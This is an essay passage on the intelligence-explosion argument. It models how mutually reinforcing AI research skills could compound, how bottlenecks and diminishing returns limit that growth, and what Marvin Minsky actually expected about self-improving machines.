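Chalmers showed that the self-improvement argument doesn't depend on the word "intelligence". It requires only that having more of some capacity, which he called G, makes a system better at creating systems with still more G, and that other abilities we care about rise with G. His G need not be the *g* that psychologists extract from test scores. Critics complained that he never specified what G was, and Hutter thought the discussion needed a more careful account of what an intelligence explosion could mean. The most natural candidate for G is skill at AI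 research.

AI research isn't one skill either. It includes writing code, designing experiments and noticing when a result is too good to be true. But a loop can work even if none of these skills improves itself. Let x be a system's skill at coding and y its skill at designing experiments, and suppose that each speeds up improvement in the other:

dx/dt = ay and dy/dt = bx

Both skills eventually grow exponentially, at a rate of √(ab). If a is 2 per year and b is 0.5, the rate is 1, and both skills double about every eight months. If b falls to zero, y stops improving and x grows only linearly. Self-improvement can therefore be exponential even if no single skill improves itself, as long as the skills form an unbroken loop in which each improves the next.

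Minsky's view gives some reason to expect that some steps in the circle will hold back the rest. Suppose AI makes 90% of the work of research a hundred times faster but leaves the other 10%, such as waiting for chips or for a person's decision, as slow as before. Research then takes 0.9/100 + 0.1 = 0.109 of the original time, which makes it about nine times faster. Even if AI did its 90% instantly, research would be only ten times faster until somebody sped up the other 10%. A ninefold speedup would still fit ten years of research into about thirteen months.

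The explosion also depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. The equations above assume that doubling a skill doubles its usefulness. Suppose instead that usefulness grows only with the square root of skill. If both skills start at 1, and a and b equal 1, each skill reaches 36 after ten years, compared with about 22,000 under the original assumption. In his report, Yudkowsky mainly asks what returns a mind gets from investing in its own thinking, and whether the process dies out or blows up. The answer depends little on whether intelligence is a suitcase word.

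Part of the loop may already exist, if AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress as much as the news reports on METR's assessment suggested. If so, this happened without anyone finding a single thing called intelligence and increasing it. We can't infer from this whether the next doubling will be easier or harder.

### What Minsky expected

Minsky described a loop like this in children. In his 1982 essay on why people think computers can't think, he denied that geniuses have any special faculty. He thought they had an unusual combination of ordinary traits, such as intense interest, stubbornness and common sense, and might also have come across better ways to learn. Most children playing with pails and sand care about filling the pails, but a child who became interested in how to learn better might enjoy "exponential learning growth", because each better way to learn would lead to others. Minsky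 thought learning itself consists of sets of skills, so he was not describing the growth of one quantity.

He expected something similar from machines. Once they had enough common sense to understand how simple programs work, he saw no special problem in giving them the insight to "understand, change, and improve themselves". He added that this might not be wise, but suspected we might need to do it anyway, since a robot on a long and important project should know whether it can finish. He also saw no reason why machines couldn't have richer mental lives than ours, since we could wire them however we liked, without the constraints evolution had placed on our brains. In a 1994 essay for Scientific American, *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, he answered yes and said that the robots would be our children.

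It is less clear when Minsky thought this would happen. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as predicting that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, and would then educate itself to genius level in a few months. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him. The part about self-education resembles what he wrote in 1982, but that year he expected it to be "a long time" before we knew enough about common sense to make machines as smart as people. He thought we were lucky to leave the choice to future generations. This doesn't prove he was misquoted, because he could have changed his mind in twelve years, but the Life quotation is poor evidence of his considered view.

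People may also credit Minsky with other researchers' forecasts. LeCun said on the podcast that Minsky had predicted in the 1960s that a computer would be the world's best chess player within ten years. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made the best-known forecast of that kind in 1958.

Minsky remained impatient with the field in old age. In *Marvin Minsky on AI*, Danaylov (2013) interviewed him about the singularity and why he thought AI progress had stalled. His long timescale was reasonable if common sense consists of a huge number of different skills and researchers have to work out how to build each kind. Training has since produced many of those skills together, without anyone designing them individually. Someone who accepts his diversity claim today therefore has much less reason than he did to expect a long wait.
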